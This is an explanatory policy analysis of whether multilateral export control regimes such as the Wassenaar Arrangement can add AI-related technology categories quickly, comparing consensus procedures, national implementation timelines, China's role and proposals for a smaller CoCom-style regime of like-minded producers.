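# Can consensus-based export control regimes add new technology categories quickly enough for AI?

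## How a technology gets onto a multilateral control list

An export control bars certain goods, software or technology from leaving a country without a government licence. Governments apply these controls to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. For example, a kind of laser used in car plants can also dazzle a soldier looking through a gunsight. In this field, "technology" means only the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product, so a set of drawings or a training course can need a licence too.

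Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) distinguish export controls, which traditionally apply to every destination, from trade sanctions, which target one state or buyer to change its behaviour. The United States and China have blurred this distinction in recent years by using export controls against each other.

An export control in one country achieves little if the buyer can order the same item from another. Supplier states have therefore formed four groups, or regimes, in which they agree on what to license. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1975, covers nuclear materials, equipment and technology. The Australia Group (1985) covers exports that could help make chemical or biological weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) covers missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, along with related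 parts and know-how. The Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) covers conventional arms and related dual-use items.

All four are informal groups that work by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no member objects. Their lists nevertheless influence controls well beyond their membership. The European Union builds its own binding list from them, and Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted controls similar to Wassenaar's, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

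Of the four regimes, Wassenaar matters most for AI. Its dual-use list already has headings for electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security, whereas the other three regimes deal with weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems. Wassenaar's lists also change most often. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) reports roughly 60 proposals a year, compared with a dozen or fewer in the Australia Group or the Missile Technology Control Regime. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began a full review in 2010, after leaving its main list largely unchanged since the 1970s. The review took three years, and members approved 54 of about 120 proposals.

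### Wassenaar's founding document and lists

Wassenaar succeeded CoCom, the Western export control committee of the Cold War. Thirty-three states founded it, and it now has 42 members, including the United States, Russia, India, Japan, Türkiye, Ukraine and every EU country except Cyprus. China applied in the 2000s, but its application stalled because members had doubts about its proliferation record. A small secretariat in Vienna runs the meetings.

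The members' commitments come from the Initial Elements of 1996, reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015). Under this text, members take all decisions by consensus and commit to controlling every item on the agreed lists. They also declare that the Arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", whereas CoCom's members had aimed their lists at communist countries. A Wassenaar member therefore has to justify a proposed control by the item's military significance, even if it has a particular country in mind.

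These commitments are less binding than they sound, because members carry them out under their own laws and at "national discretion". In a footnote, Russia and Ukraine describe the dual-use list as a reference list to help them choose what to control. The footnote also named France until France had its name removed in 2009.

There are two lists. The Munitions List covers arms. The Dual-Use List has ten headings, running from advanced materials to aerospace, and under each heading there are separate sections for equipment, production and test gear, materials, software and technology. To qualify for the second list, an item must be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. Members also weigh it against four further criteria:

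- whether buyers can get it from countries outside the Arrangement;
- whether governments can control its export effectively;
- whether drafters can specify it clearly and objectively;
- whether another regime already controls it.

A member that objects to a new control can reasonably cite foreign availability whenever a non-member makes the same item. Because China is not a member, this argument applies to many modern industrial products. Another criterion, whether the item can be controlled, is a problem because some items cross borders without passing through customs.

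### One proposal, from draft to law

Only a state can submit a proposal to change the list. The idea may come from a defence ministry that notices no entry covers a new device, or from a company that complains it needs licences for a product its foreign competitors sell freely. Governments with large industries consult widely before they submit a proposal. The US Commerce Department does this through technical advisory committees. One of them had "Ideas for Wassenaar Proposals 2023" on its agenda in April 2022, according to *Information System Technical Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022) on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows official notices.

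The drafter then fills in a form with thirteen sections, including the current and proposed text, the technical justification, the criteria for control, and a date for reviewing the entry. No section is for naming the country that the control should keep the item from. To justify a new or wider control, the drafter usually describes a military danger. Evans quotes a 2007 proposal in which the drafter warned that fibre lasers were light and efficient enough for a portable weapon that would be hazardous to the naked eye at hundreds of metres or more. A sensible drafter also finds out whether a similar proposal has failed before, and how the new wording would affect companies in other member states.

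In early March the proposing state uploads its proposal to a secure system. The secretariat compiles the history of earlier changes to that part of the list, and the other governments work out their positions.

The real negotiation takes place in the Experts Group, a body of national technical specialists. It usually holds two formal sessions of about two weeks each, one in spring or early summer and one in autumn. When Evans wrote, the United States, Britain and Russia typically sent ten or more delegates each, while Latvia, Luxembourg and Malta rarely sent any. Company engineers sometimes attend, but only as part of a state's delegation, and they must speak for that state.

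At the first session, the experts sort the proposals and set up working groups for the difficult ones. Members may submit counter-proposals. The session ends with a poll of every state's position on every proposal, so the proposer knows which states object. Over the summer, the proposer meets with them, informally or one to one, to look for parameters and values that everyone can accept. They might raise a power level or exempt a civilian use, for example.

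If members agree at the autumn session, the text goes to the plenary. Otherwise, they either drop the proposal or carry it into the next year. An unwritten rule limits discussion of a proposal to three years, after which its sponsor has to withdraw and reformulate it.

Members formally adopt list changes at the yearly plenary, a two-day meeting usually held in early December. Most attendees have not negotiated the texts. Their job is to give political approval or explain why their government withholds it. The experts try hard to resolve political disputes beforehand, but they do not always succeed. Evans recorded in 2014, long before the current dispute over Russia's vetoes, that several states had vetoed every list change in a given year to make a larger political point.

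Each of the 42 members has to put a plenary decision into effect in its own law, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page warns exporters that dates of entry into effect may vary from state to state. Where national law uses the Wassenaar lists directly, the change is immediate. Where officials must translate the text or fit it into a differently organised national list, Evans found that it could take almost a year. Britain fits the entries into its own list, and the UK government's *UK Export Control List* (2025) marks those of Wassenaar origin with a W.

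Under the EU's dual-use regulation, the European Commission may amend the common EU list to match what member states have accepted in the regimes. The Commission consults national experts and adopts an amending regulation. The Council and the European Parliament then have two months to object, according to a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie on the 2025 update.

### Two different vetoes

Any Wassenaar member can block a change to the control list, but none can block another member's export. People often confuse the two powers, and even specialist references make this mistake. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement* gives "the absence of a veto of revisions of these lists" as one difference from CoCom. That cannot be right, since the founding document requires consensus for all decisions and a list revision is a decision. The same passage then correctly describes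 the discretion that governments have over transfers.

Once an item is on the list, each government decides alone whether to license a given sale. Members monitor one another mainly through notification. For items on the two more sensitive sub-lists, a state that approves a sale must tell the others within 60 days if one of them refused an essentially identical sale in the previous three years. It does not need their permission. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that CoCom, by contrast, had a "no undercut" rule, under which members were not supposed to make a sale that another had refused.

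Any single government can keep a new technology off the list for everyone, and can still sell it once it is listed.

### The list as a minimum

If a member blocks a new entry, other members can still control the technology themselves, because the Wassenaar lists are a minimum and the founding document does not stop members from controlling more. Members have long accepted that some risky exports will involve unlisted items, and in 2003 they adopted a statement of understanding on controlling such items. Bromley and Maletta treat each state as having the right to determine the content of its export controls. In 2024 several members, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, used that freedom to impose national controls on quantum computers or advanced chip technology.

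If a proposal is blocked, a national control binds exporters in only one country. It gives the other 41 members no reason to change their laws, and it does not appear on the Wassenaar lists that some non-members copy.

The majority also cannot remove a member that keeps objecting. The founding document has criteria for admitting states by consensus but no procedure for expelling them. CSIS points out that all 42 members would have to agree to an expulsion, including the member being expelled.

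### New categories and changed thresholds

Members often update the lists by changing existing entries. They raise or lower a technical limit, clarify a definition or delete an entry that no longer matters. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) describes typical changes. It records clearer entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and the removal of certain temperature sensors, but mentions no new kind of technology.

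A new category covers a kind of technology that was not on the list before, while a changed threshold revises the limit on something already listed. The Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 plenary did both. Members agreed the first controls on systems for monitoring internet traffic and loosened the existing limits on digital computers. They already had a text, a unit of measurement and years of licensing experience for the computers, but they had to define the surveillance systems from scratch and make a case that these met the selection criteria. In AI, revising the performance limit for computers would change a threshold, and listing trained models for the first time would add a new category.

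The process can fail even at setting thresholds when the technology advances quickly. CoCom measured computers by "composite theoretical performance", a metric its members invented for export control. Companies used it for nothing else, and manufacturers had to take new measurements to learn whether they needed a licence. Wassenaar inherited the metric. In the 1990s, according to Evans, a change to the lists took around two years to get from proposal to national law. Computer performance was likely to double in that time, so negotiators were setting limits for machines that nobody had yet built. Later, people learned to link ordinary computers into large networks, which made limits on single machines much less effective. Members kept a much-reduced version of the old entry and shifted their attention to the software that links the computers.

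Evans concludes from cases like this one that a definition has to stay valid for at least as long as it takes to amend the list.

### Where the time goes

A hypothetical proposal with real dates illustrates how long that is. Suppose that American officials first discussed the proposal at the advisory committee meeting of April 2022, that the United States submitted it in March 2023, and that every member accepted it at the first attempt. The plenary of 30 November 2023 would have adopted it. According to the European Commission's *2024 Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* (2024), the Commission put the regimes' 2023 decisions into a regulation on 5 September 2024. The regulation then went through two months of scrutiny.

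| Stage | Dates | Approximate time | Source of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting in the proposing state | April 2022 to March 2023 | 10 months | National preparation |
| Experts Group and plenary | March to November 2023 | 9 months | Consensus and the yearly calendar |
| Preparing the EU regulation | December 2023 to September 2024 | 9 months | EU law |
| Scrutiny by Council and Parliament | September to November 2024 | 2 months | EU law |
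| Total | April 2022 to November 2024 | 30 months | |

In this best case, seeking consensus takes less than a third of the time. Most of the delay is domestic, before the proposal reaches Vienna or after it leaves. An exporter in a country that applies the Wassenaar lists directly would have faced the new control eleven months before one in Germany or Italy, unless those governments had acted on their own in the meantime.

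The EU stage is slow partly by design, because the Commission gathers a year's decisions from all four regimes into a single regulation, and a Wassenaar decision may wait for the others. The formal steps are quicker. In 2025 the Commission consulted national experts on 12 June and adopted the regulation on 8 September (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025*, 2025). That regulation also included some items not yet on the Wassenaar list.

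An objection that lasts through the autumn session delays a proposal by a full year, because the next plenary is twelve months away. A proposal that used all three of its permitted years and passed at the last plenary would spend 33 months in negotiation. The total would rise from 30 months to 54, with well over half spent reaching consensus. CSIS's estimate that adding a technology can take up to three years is consistent with the three-year rule if it refers only to the stage in Vienna. The 54-month total also assumes that the proposal eventually passes, but a member that keeps objecting can keep an item off the list indefinitely.

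Some of the time in the second row of the table comes from the meeting schedule and would remain under majority voting. When the pandemic led members to cancel their 2020 meetings, the 2019 lists stayed in force, although nobody had vetoed the proposals meant for that December. An official of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, later said that those proposals had rolled over to 2021, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Planning New Emerging Tech Controls, Preparing for Virtual Wassenaar Meetings* (2021).

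The Wassenaar Arrangement's yearly schedule is more a habit than a rule. Its founding document calls for a plenary "at least once a year", so members could meet more often. In 2004 they amended an appendix to that document by consensus without waiting for the December plenary. They used a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless someone objects before a deadline. The amendment was a small correction to a reporting form, not a contested new control.

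## The case for working through the existing regimes

In June 2026, Bromley and Maletta of SIPRI argued for keeping the four regimes and repairing them. They were worried about governments using export controls as weapons in trade disputes, as China has done with critical minerals, and were not writing about AI. They want the United States to take an active part in the regimes again, and the European Union and "middle powers" such as Australia to coordinate more closely and resist copying the United States and China.

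These states already do much of the regimes' routine work. Australia acts as the Australia Group's informal secretariat, France is the contact point for the missile regime, and Japan is the contact point for the nuclear regime. Many of these states depend on both China and the United States for supplies. The EU "fully supports" the regimes, according to a 2026 report by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. Australia's defence department funds SIPRI's work on Chinese export controls. In September 2026, SIPRI held a workshop in Canberra on how Australia and like-minded states could protect the regimes' legitimacy (SIPRI 2026).

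Supporters of working through the existing regimes argue that governments accept controls that name no target country and that non-members copy the regimes' lists. They also argue that the expert meetings produce usable definitions even when members fail to adopt them, and that no proposed replacement has won support.

### Controls that name no country

Regime controls apply to every destination and are based on a security reason that all members have accepted. Bromley and Maletta think this gives them a legitimacy that controls aimed at a rival do not have.

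Singapore, a trading hub outside Wassenaar, gives the multilateral regimes the force of law but says it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral controls. Its foreign minister drew this distinction in early 2025, when parliament was debating whether companies used the country to get around American limits on AI chips (Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question*, 2025). Nvidia had booked 22% of its sales to entities with operations in Singapore, although only about 1% physically arrived there. The government repeated the point after an American indictment over AI technology diverted to China (Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls*, 2026). Both times, ministers added that they would not condone companies using Singapore's good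 name to evade foreign rules, so American controls still carry some weight there.

Many governments are suspicious of the regimes too. According to Giovanna Maletta and Fei Su of SIPRI, the UN General Assembly adopted three resolutions on China's initiative, in 2021, 2022 and 2024, that criticise both national and multilateral controls for placing "undue restrictions" on peaceful uses of technology. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, has complained of this for decades. India and Mexico were once sceptical as well, but both later joined at least one regime.

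The claim therefore holds as a comparison, because Singapore enforces regime controls as its own law and regards American ones as another country's business. But Balakrishnan was speaking of controls that the regimes had "agreed upon". If one member blocks a proposal, Singapore has no such duty to enforce it, even if every other member supports it.

### How completely non-members copy the lists

Bauer, Brockmann and colleagues wrote in *The export control regimes*, a chapter of SIPRI's 2018 yearbook, that an "ever-increasing number of non-members" apply the regimes' lists. In a University of Liège working draft, *Countries having adopted the EU dual-use list as national control list*, Michel and Paile (2021) compared national lists with the EU's, which incorporates those of all four regimes. They found 21 countries and territories outside Wassenaar that had adopted the EU list or were about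 to, including Malaysia, Pakistan, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates. Sixteen of these lists matched the EU's exactly, and five had added national items.

An exact match can still be out of date, because most of these governments update their lists only when they choose to.

| Non-member | Match with the EU list | Latest version recorded | How updates happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Exact | 2020 | Ministerial order |
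| Hong Kong | Exact | 2020 | Case by case |
| Panama | Exact | 2019 | Automatic link to the EU list |
| Malaysia | Exact | 2016 | Ministerial order |
| Georgia | Exact | 2014 | Government decision |
| Moldova | Exact | 2002 | Not recorded |

Only Panama and Bosnia had a clear automatic link to updates of the EU control list. Michel and Paile put question marks beside three other Balkan countries. The Philippines and the United Arab Emirates had no such link but in practice followed each update. Laos and Thailand had not yet published their regulations. In Central Asia, Kyrgyzstan's list only partly matched the EU list, and Uzbekistan had no list.

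Few non-members promise to keep up with changes to the regimes' control lists. The Australia Group invites non-members to declare formally that they will follow its guidelines and lists, but SIPRI's 2020 yearbook named only Kazakhstan as having done so.

Because other governments copy the lists, new entries spread widely but slowly. A new AI entry might take effect in Singapore within a year or so of reaching the EU list, and in Moldova many years later. The governments in the Liège table also follow the EU's list and receive Wassenaar's items only through it. Since 2025 the EU list has included some items that Wassenaar never adopted, and Panama's law incorporates EU amendments regardless of their origin. Part of the reach that supporters credit to the regimes therefore comes from the EU, and would continue even if Wassenaar were deadlocked.

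Wassenaar officials encourage countries to copy the regime's control lists. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), who heads the secretariat, called the lists "a public good" open to any country. Molnár also said the secretariat's regular outreach includes 45 partner countries.

### Definitions that outlive a failed proposal

The claim about definitions is the most important of the four for new technology. Bromley and Maletta concede that Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. They argue that it still gave states a place to discuss controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), which governments and the EU then adopted themselves.

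If only one state still objects after the Experts Group's negotiations, the others have a text that they have all examined and can accept. Each could put the same wording into its own law. Exporters in different countries would then face the same test for whether a machine needs a licence, and governments would not have to renegotiate the wording in pairs.

The EU's next steps fit this account. The EEAS reports that several member states placed national controls on technologies that the regimes had blocked. In June 2025 all the member states agreed that uniform controls were feasible, and the Commission added the items to the EU list that September. The EU added more items a year later. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), the new entries covered some advanced computing chips, equipment for making and inspecting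 the masks used in extreme ultraviolet chipmaking, and single-wafer cleaning machines. The update combined the regimes' 2025 decisions with further commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar.

It is harder to establish how much of the wording came from the Wassenaar meetings in Vienna. The deliberations are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the working drafts with the national laws. Bromley and Maletta credit the forum with discussion but do not say that its experts wrote the definitions. The sponsoring government drafts a text before the experts see it, and some of the final wording may have changed little after that. The sequence of events makes it likely that the meetings helped, but it cannot show that states would have failed to agree on definitions without them.

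Critics can fairly object that if a forum can define technologies but not adopt controls, it only hosts discussions, which like-minded governments could hold elsewhere without Russia. Russia's presence may even do harm, because a government proposing a control has to explain why the technology is militarily dangerous. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Russia has tended to treat Wassenaar's exchanges of information as a chance to gather intelligence.

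Supporters can reply that Wassenaar still updates its control lists. In 2025 members raised the energy-density limit for rechargeable cells and revised the power limits for lasers, and the thousands of older entries remain in force. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter of its 2026 yearbook, reports that all four regimes kept making small updates and holding technical discussions throughout 2025. Supporters can also argue that these discussions are useful because their conclusions become law across the EU.

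That is a good reason to keep the regimes, but a much weaker argument for using them to add AI. The 2025 changes adjusted existing entries, and a definition that states adopt one by one lacks the standing that Singapore gives to agreed controls. The regimes' technical discussions also depend on who attends. Bromley and Maletta write that in March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back its contacts with foreign governments. Without American specialists, the remaining experts would struggle to write a sound entry on advanced chips or AI models.

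### The lack of a replacement

Commentators have proposed other arrangements, but Bromley and Maletta find that none has gained much support. They see this and the survival of the existing regimes as a sign that governments still value the regimes. SIPRI's yearbook chapter likewise found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle the existing instruments.

The regimes' survival is weak evidence that they work well, though. The missile regime held no plenary in 2025 because its members could not agree on a chair, and nine EU states have waited years to join that regime. The Nuclear Suppliers Group met but again failed to agree on a public statement, and it was deadlocked for a time over its next chair. Governments may be keeping the regimes because they would gain nothing by leaving, even if they expect little from them.

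The United States has also begun to gather partners on AI elsewhere. In December 2025 it convened a summit on securing the supply chain for AI and semiconductors, which produced the Pax Silica Declaration. Digital Policy Alert's *United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Netherlands, United Kingdom* also names Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Australia as participants. Three of the nine, Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, are outside Wassenaar. A supply chain declaration falls far short of a shared control list, so Bromley and Maletta's claim stands for now. But the summit suggests states will join a new group on AI if the United States offers one.

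### China outside the room

A regime that leaves out a leading AI producer can control only part of the supply. China holds about 60% of the world's AI patents, according to UN figures quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Patents are a crude measure of ability, and the draft export controls described in the same article are better evidence. In October 2026 two Chinese ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission. Of its 40 additions, 23 concern AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. It would restrict exports of designs for stacked AI chips.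 Technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt.

China was thus drafting its own AI entries without waiting for any regime. Maletta and Su find that since 2020 China has structured its control lists more like Wassenaar's, but has extended its controls far beyond what the regimes have agreed, especially on critical materials.

China's relations with the regimes were once warmer. In the early 2000s, NTI noted that Beijing had stopped calling them discriminatory and begun to treat them as models. Kerr and Boese report in *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups* that China formally applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group on 26 January 2004 and opened talks on joining the missile regime two weeks later. The nuclear group admitted China that year, but the missile regime did not.

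China probably explored joining Wassenaar but never formally applied, though sources conflict. Bromley and Maletta write that it did apply and lost interest once the application stalled. A diplomatic source in Vienna told the South China Morning Post that China had "never actually applied" (*Will China join or kill this 30-year-old weapon control club?*, 2026). Chinese documents support the second account. *China and Multilateral Export Control Mechanisms* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2010) and the white paper reproduced in *China's Export Controls* (China Daily, 2021) both mention a formal application to the missile regime, but only contacts and dialogue with Wassenaar. There were five rounds of that dialogue, the last in 2008. Since Beijing openly acknowledges its failed application to the missile regime, it had little reason to hide one to Wassenaar.

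This complicates SIPRI's proposal. Bromley and Maletta suggest that members review China's pending applications to Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the missile regime. They hope that small steps towards including China would encourage it to drop controls that exceed the agreed standards and eventually align its own with them. They call this "highly challenging" and do not promise results. If China has no application pending at Wassenaar, it would have to apply first, and it shows little sign of wanting to. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) refers to maintaining "contacts" with Wassenaar and instead backs developing countries' call for universal, nondiscriminatory agreements. Every existing member, including the United States and Japan, would also have to consent.

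Chinese membership would weaken the argument from foreign availability, since other members could no longer oppose an AI control on the grounds that China sells the same thing and has made no commitment to restrict it. There is also an encouraging precedent in nuclear exports, where China says it routinely updates its control lists to match those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

However, admitting another major power would add another veto. Russia has belonged to Wassenaar from the start, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation judges that membership has not improved Russia's approval of exports to unstable regions as expected. Russia has also sometimes obstructed updates to the lists. China would have a stronger motive to object than Russia does, because the American restrictions on advanced chips are aimed at China. A second objector might change little while Russia is blocking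 new entries, but if Russia relented, China could keep blocking them alone, and the other members could not expel it.

If the goal is to add AI categories quickly, the drawbacks of Chinese membership seem to outweigh the benefits, since China can follow the lists without joining. Wassenaar already briefs non-members on changes, and China's justice ministry said in 2024 that some entries on China's own control list, including those for drones, came from the Wassenaar list.

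## The case for a smaller regime of like-minded producers

The alternative to admitting China, which might add another veto, is to leave out the states most likely to object. Some American specialists want the countries that make the key technologies to form a new regime. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress, calls such restricted groups "plurilateral" because their members have closely related interests. A "multilateral" regime such as Wassenaar is open to almost any state the members agree to admit.

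### Wolf and Weinstein's fifth regime

The best-known proposal comes from Kevin Wolf, who oversaw the US Commerce Department's dual-use controls from 2010 to 2017, and Emily Weinstein, then a researcher at Georgetown University. In *COCOM's Daughter?* (2022), they argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had created an opening. Until then, most American allies had little legal power to control items not on a regime's list. After the invasion, they changed their laws and restricted exports of unlisted goods to Russia and Belarus. Wolf and Weinstein wanted to make this cooperation permanent before the urgency faded.

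Their first reason for a new regime is Russia, which belongs to three of the existing four and has a veto in each. But they do not think that removing Russia would be enough, because the regimes' mandates cover only weapons and the items needed to make or use them. They also want controls that would:

- counter China's drive for dominance in important technologies;
- make allied supply chains more secure;
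- stop governments from using commercial technology to abuse human rights;
- keep civilian technology out of the Chinese and Russian defence industries.

Wassenaar's founding rule against targeting particular states rules out much of this, however its members vote.

A year later, Wolf and Weinstein added in *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed* that the regimes would be too slow for modern technology even without Russia, but they gave no timings to support this. Their first article contains a partial counterexample, since it credits the first Trump administration with persuading the existing regimes to control 37 emerging technologies. But all 37 fell within the existing mandates, so they do not weaken the argument about aims.

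How much the mandates matter for AI depends on why a government wants the control. A government that fears a model could help an army plan attacks or design weapons can make that case under Wassenaar's own criteria, but those criteria don't cover keeping Chinese companies from catching up. If the concern is military, a new regime would be justified only if it were faster or left out states that would object.

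Wolf and Weinstein would keep the existing regimes and add a fifth. The allies would first compile the controls they had already agreed against Russia in a common document. They would then write a charter and quickly adopt one new measure to prove that the group worked. This would most likely be a shared licence requirement for unlisted items going to military users in countries under arms embargoes, including China. In return, members would remove export control barriers to trade among themselves, and the United States would stop applying most of its extraterritorial controls to exports from member countries.

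The 2022 article leaves some large questions open, including which countries should form the core group and how to tell a security control from trade protection. It also does not propose a voting rule, which is a serious gap because much of the case against the old regimes rests on their requirement for consensus.

By 2023 Wolf and Weinstein accepted that a new regime might take many years. For the meantime, they proposed ten standards for national export control systems. One would give each government clear legal power to impose controls quickly on unlisted items, or on particular countries, buyers and uses. This could save more time than a new forum would, because national and EU procedures took 21 of the 30 months from an American draft to an EU regulation in the best case described earlier.

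### Staff, vision and retaliation

Most people who responded to the first article politely said that a new regime would be too difficult or unnecessary. Wolf and Weinstein answered three objections.

Some critics said export control agencies had no staff to spare because they were already busy coordinating the measures against Russia. Wolf and Weinstein agreed, but thought the agencies should ask their legislatures for more experts. They argued that every alternative would be worse in the end, since the old regimes could not reform while Russia had a veto, and unilateral controls would cause friction with allies. They assumed the US government would be willing to invest in this work. That is harder to assume after reports that, in 2025, the Commerce Department restricted its staff's contacts with foreign governments.

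Others objected that no country had a clear vision of which technologies the regime would cover or who would join. Wolf and Weinstein replied that the allies should create that vision together, and that a small group of allies and partners makes almost all the core enabling technologies. Calling for a shared vision only restates the task. The concentration of producers is a good argument for a smaller regime in the case of chipmaking tools, where a few companies in a few countries dominate, but a weaker one for AI models, because China trains large models of its own and has drafted export controls on them.

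The third objection was that countries with close economic ties to China would stay out for fear of retaliation. Wolf and Weinstein called this a legitimate concern but answered that a coalition could reduce the harm, as Lithuania's partners had when China punished it in a dispute over Taiwan. But Lithuania sold very little to China, so its example is less reassuring for a country like the Netherlands, whose largest company earns a fifth of its revenue there.

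The idea had official support for a time, but no new regime followed. Export Compliance Daily's *New Export Control Regime Could Reduce Trade Tensions, Counter China, Professor Says* (2022) reported that senior Commerce officials, including Secretary Gina Raimondo, backed one and said they were working to create it.

### How CoCom worked

CoCom, the model in Wolf and Weinstein's title, began work in Paris in January 1950, after the United States and its allies held talks in 1949. Its eventual 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country of the time except Iceland. It had no treaty, and Casey notes that members kept its operations largely out of public view so that governments could take part without provoking criticism at home.

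Members maintained three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods with military uses. They needed unanimity to change a list and to approve many individual sales. If a government wanted to let a company sell a listed item to a communist country, it asked the committee for an exception, and any other member could refuse, a power that Wassenaar's members lack. For less sensitive items, the government could approve the sale itself and inform the others.

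CoCom's unanimity rule made it easy to block sales of listed items but hard to list new ones, because any one member could veto either a sale or an addition to the list. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States blocked exceptions for Soviet buyers on its own by refusing to approve them. An AI regime that copied CoCom's rules would therefore be good at restricting technologies it had already listed, but would have the same difficulty as Wassenaar in adding new ones.

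CoCom was not quick either. For much of its history, members reviewed the full lists only every few years. A review that began in October 1982 did not produce new limits on computers until July 1984, even though the members were close allies and the Soviet Union was not among them.

### What held CoCom together

Advocates of a new CoCom often overlook that the original, like Wassenaar, required unanimity. If CoCom was more cohesive than Wassenaar, the voting rule cannot explain why. The better explanation is that CoCom's members feared the same adversary and many of them depended on the United States.

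Under the Battle Act of 1951, any country that allowed exports of controlled technologies to the Soviet bloc risked losing "all military, economic, or financial assistance" from the United States, as Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* recounts. Western Europe was then rebuilding with American aid and relied on American troops, so its governments could not ignore that risk. The law let the president make exceptions, and no president ever cut off a CoCom member's aid under it.

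Requiring unanimity did not keep the allies' controls aligned when they judged the threat differently. During the Korean War, members adopted stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union. Britain came to see the extra restrictions as pointless and dropped them in 1957 over American objections, and most other members soon did the same. By the 1980s the committee treated China more leniently than the Soviet Union, under what a slide deck by Akin Gump (2022), Wolf's law firm, calls a "Green Line".

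American pressure also had limits. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline by extending US controls to the foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign firms using American technology. Britain and France told their companies to honour the contracts. The administration lifted the measures within five months.

The worst known breach came to light in 1987. Earlier in the decade, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. The exporters obtained their licences by describing the machines as simpler models, so CoCom never got to veto the sale. It had no police or courts and depended on each government to check its own exporters. Most of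 the punishment came from Washington. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and shut both parent companies out of US government contracts. Japan and Norway tightened their enforcement after the scandal.

CoCom also had an easier job than a successor would. A paper from the Jamestown Foundation (2023) points out that the Soviet Union and China had chosen to trade little with the West, so members gave up few sales by restricting exports to them. China is now deeply integrated into the world economy. The paper still recommends a new CoCom, arguing that American controls alone will not be enough.

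The shared threat is weaker today as well. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that Europe's main security problem is Russia, not China, and that Washington's criticism of NATO and its apparent accommodation of Moscow have made Europeans suspicious. He thinks they might agree to control technology going to China but will not respond well to threats. CoCom's members lost their common adversary when the Soviet Union collapsed, and they dissolved the committee in 1994.

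### A "CoCom 2.0" for chipmaking tools

The proposals of 2026 are narrower than Wolf and Weinstein's. Just Security calls for a "CoCom 2.0" that would begin with semiconductor manufacturing equipment, the machines for making and testing chips. Its members would be the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. If it worked, the members would extend it to the rest of the chip supply chain.

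If the regime starts with one sector, its members can agree on a list of machines without first settling what counts as an economic threat or a human rights abuse. Controlling chipmaking tools is also a practical way to slow Chinese AI without defining AI, since advanced models need advanced chips. However, these controls would not cover models that are already trained.

Two American bills would use diplomacy and pressure to align allies' export controls. One of them, the STRIDE Act, would direct the secretary of state to seek shared objectives with allies for controls across the chip supply chain, including machines, chemicals and design software. Just Security suggests pairing the act with trade incentives, like those in an agreement that offers Taiwan better access to the American market and requires it to adopt part of the US export control rules.

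The MATCH Act, short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware, would penalise allies that did not cooperate. Just Security compares it to the Battle Act. The version before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets this timetable:

| Time after enactment | Step |
|---|---|
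| Immediately | US officials start asking allied producers to adopt matching controls |
| 90 days | US agencies identify the critical equipment, and the advanced chip plants in China and other countries of concern |
| 120 days | The agencies report to Congress on the negotiations |
| 240 days | The agencies certify that every allied producer has equivalent controls, or list those that do not |
| 300 days | Final deadline if the commerce secretary uses the single 60-day waiver |
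| Five years | The law expires |

If any ally were on the list at the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to the critical equipment exported from that country. It could do so through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to foreign-made items produced with US technology, or by restricting the American parts that foreign machines contain. Companies would also need licences to service machines at the listed Chinese plants, and officials would normally refuse them. If an ally later adopted equivalent controls, the United States could lift the American ones. If the ally then weakened its rules, the United States would have to reimpose the American controls within 60 days of establishing that it had done so.

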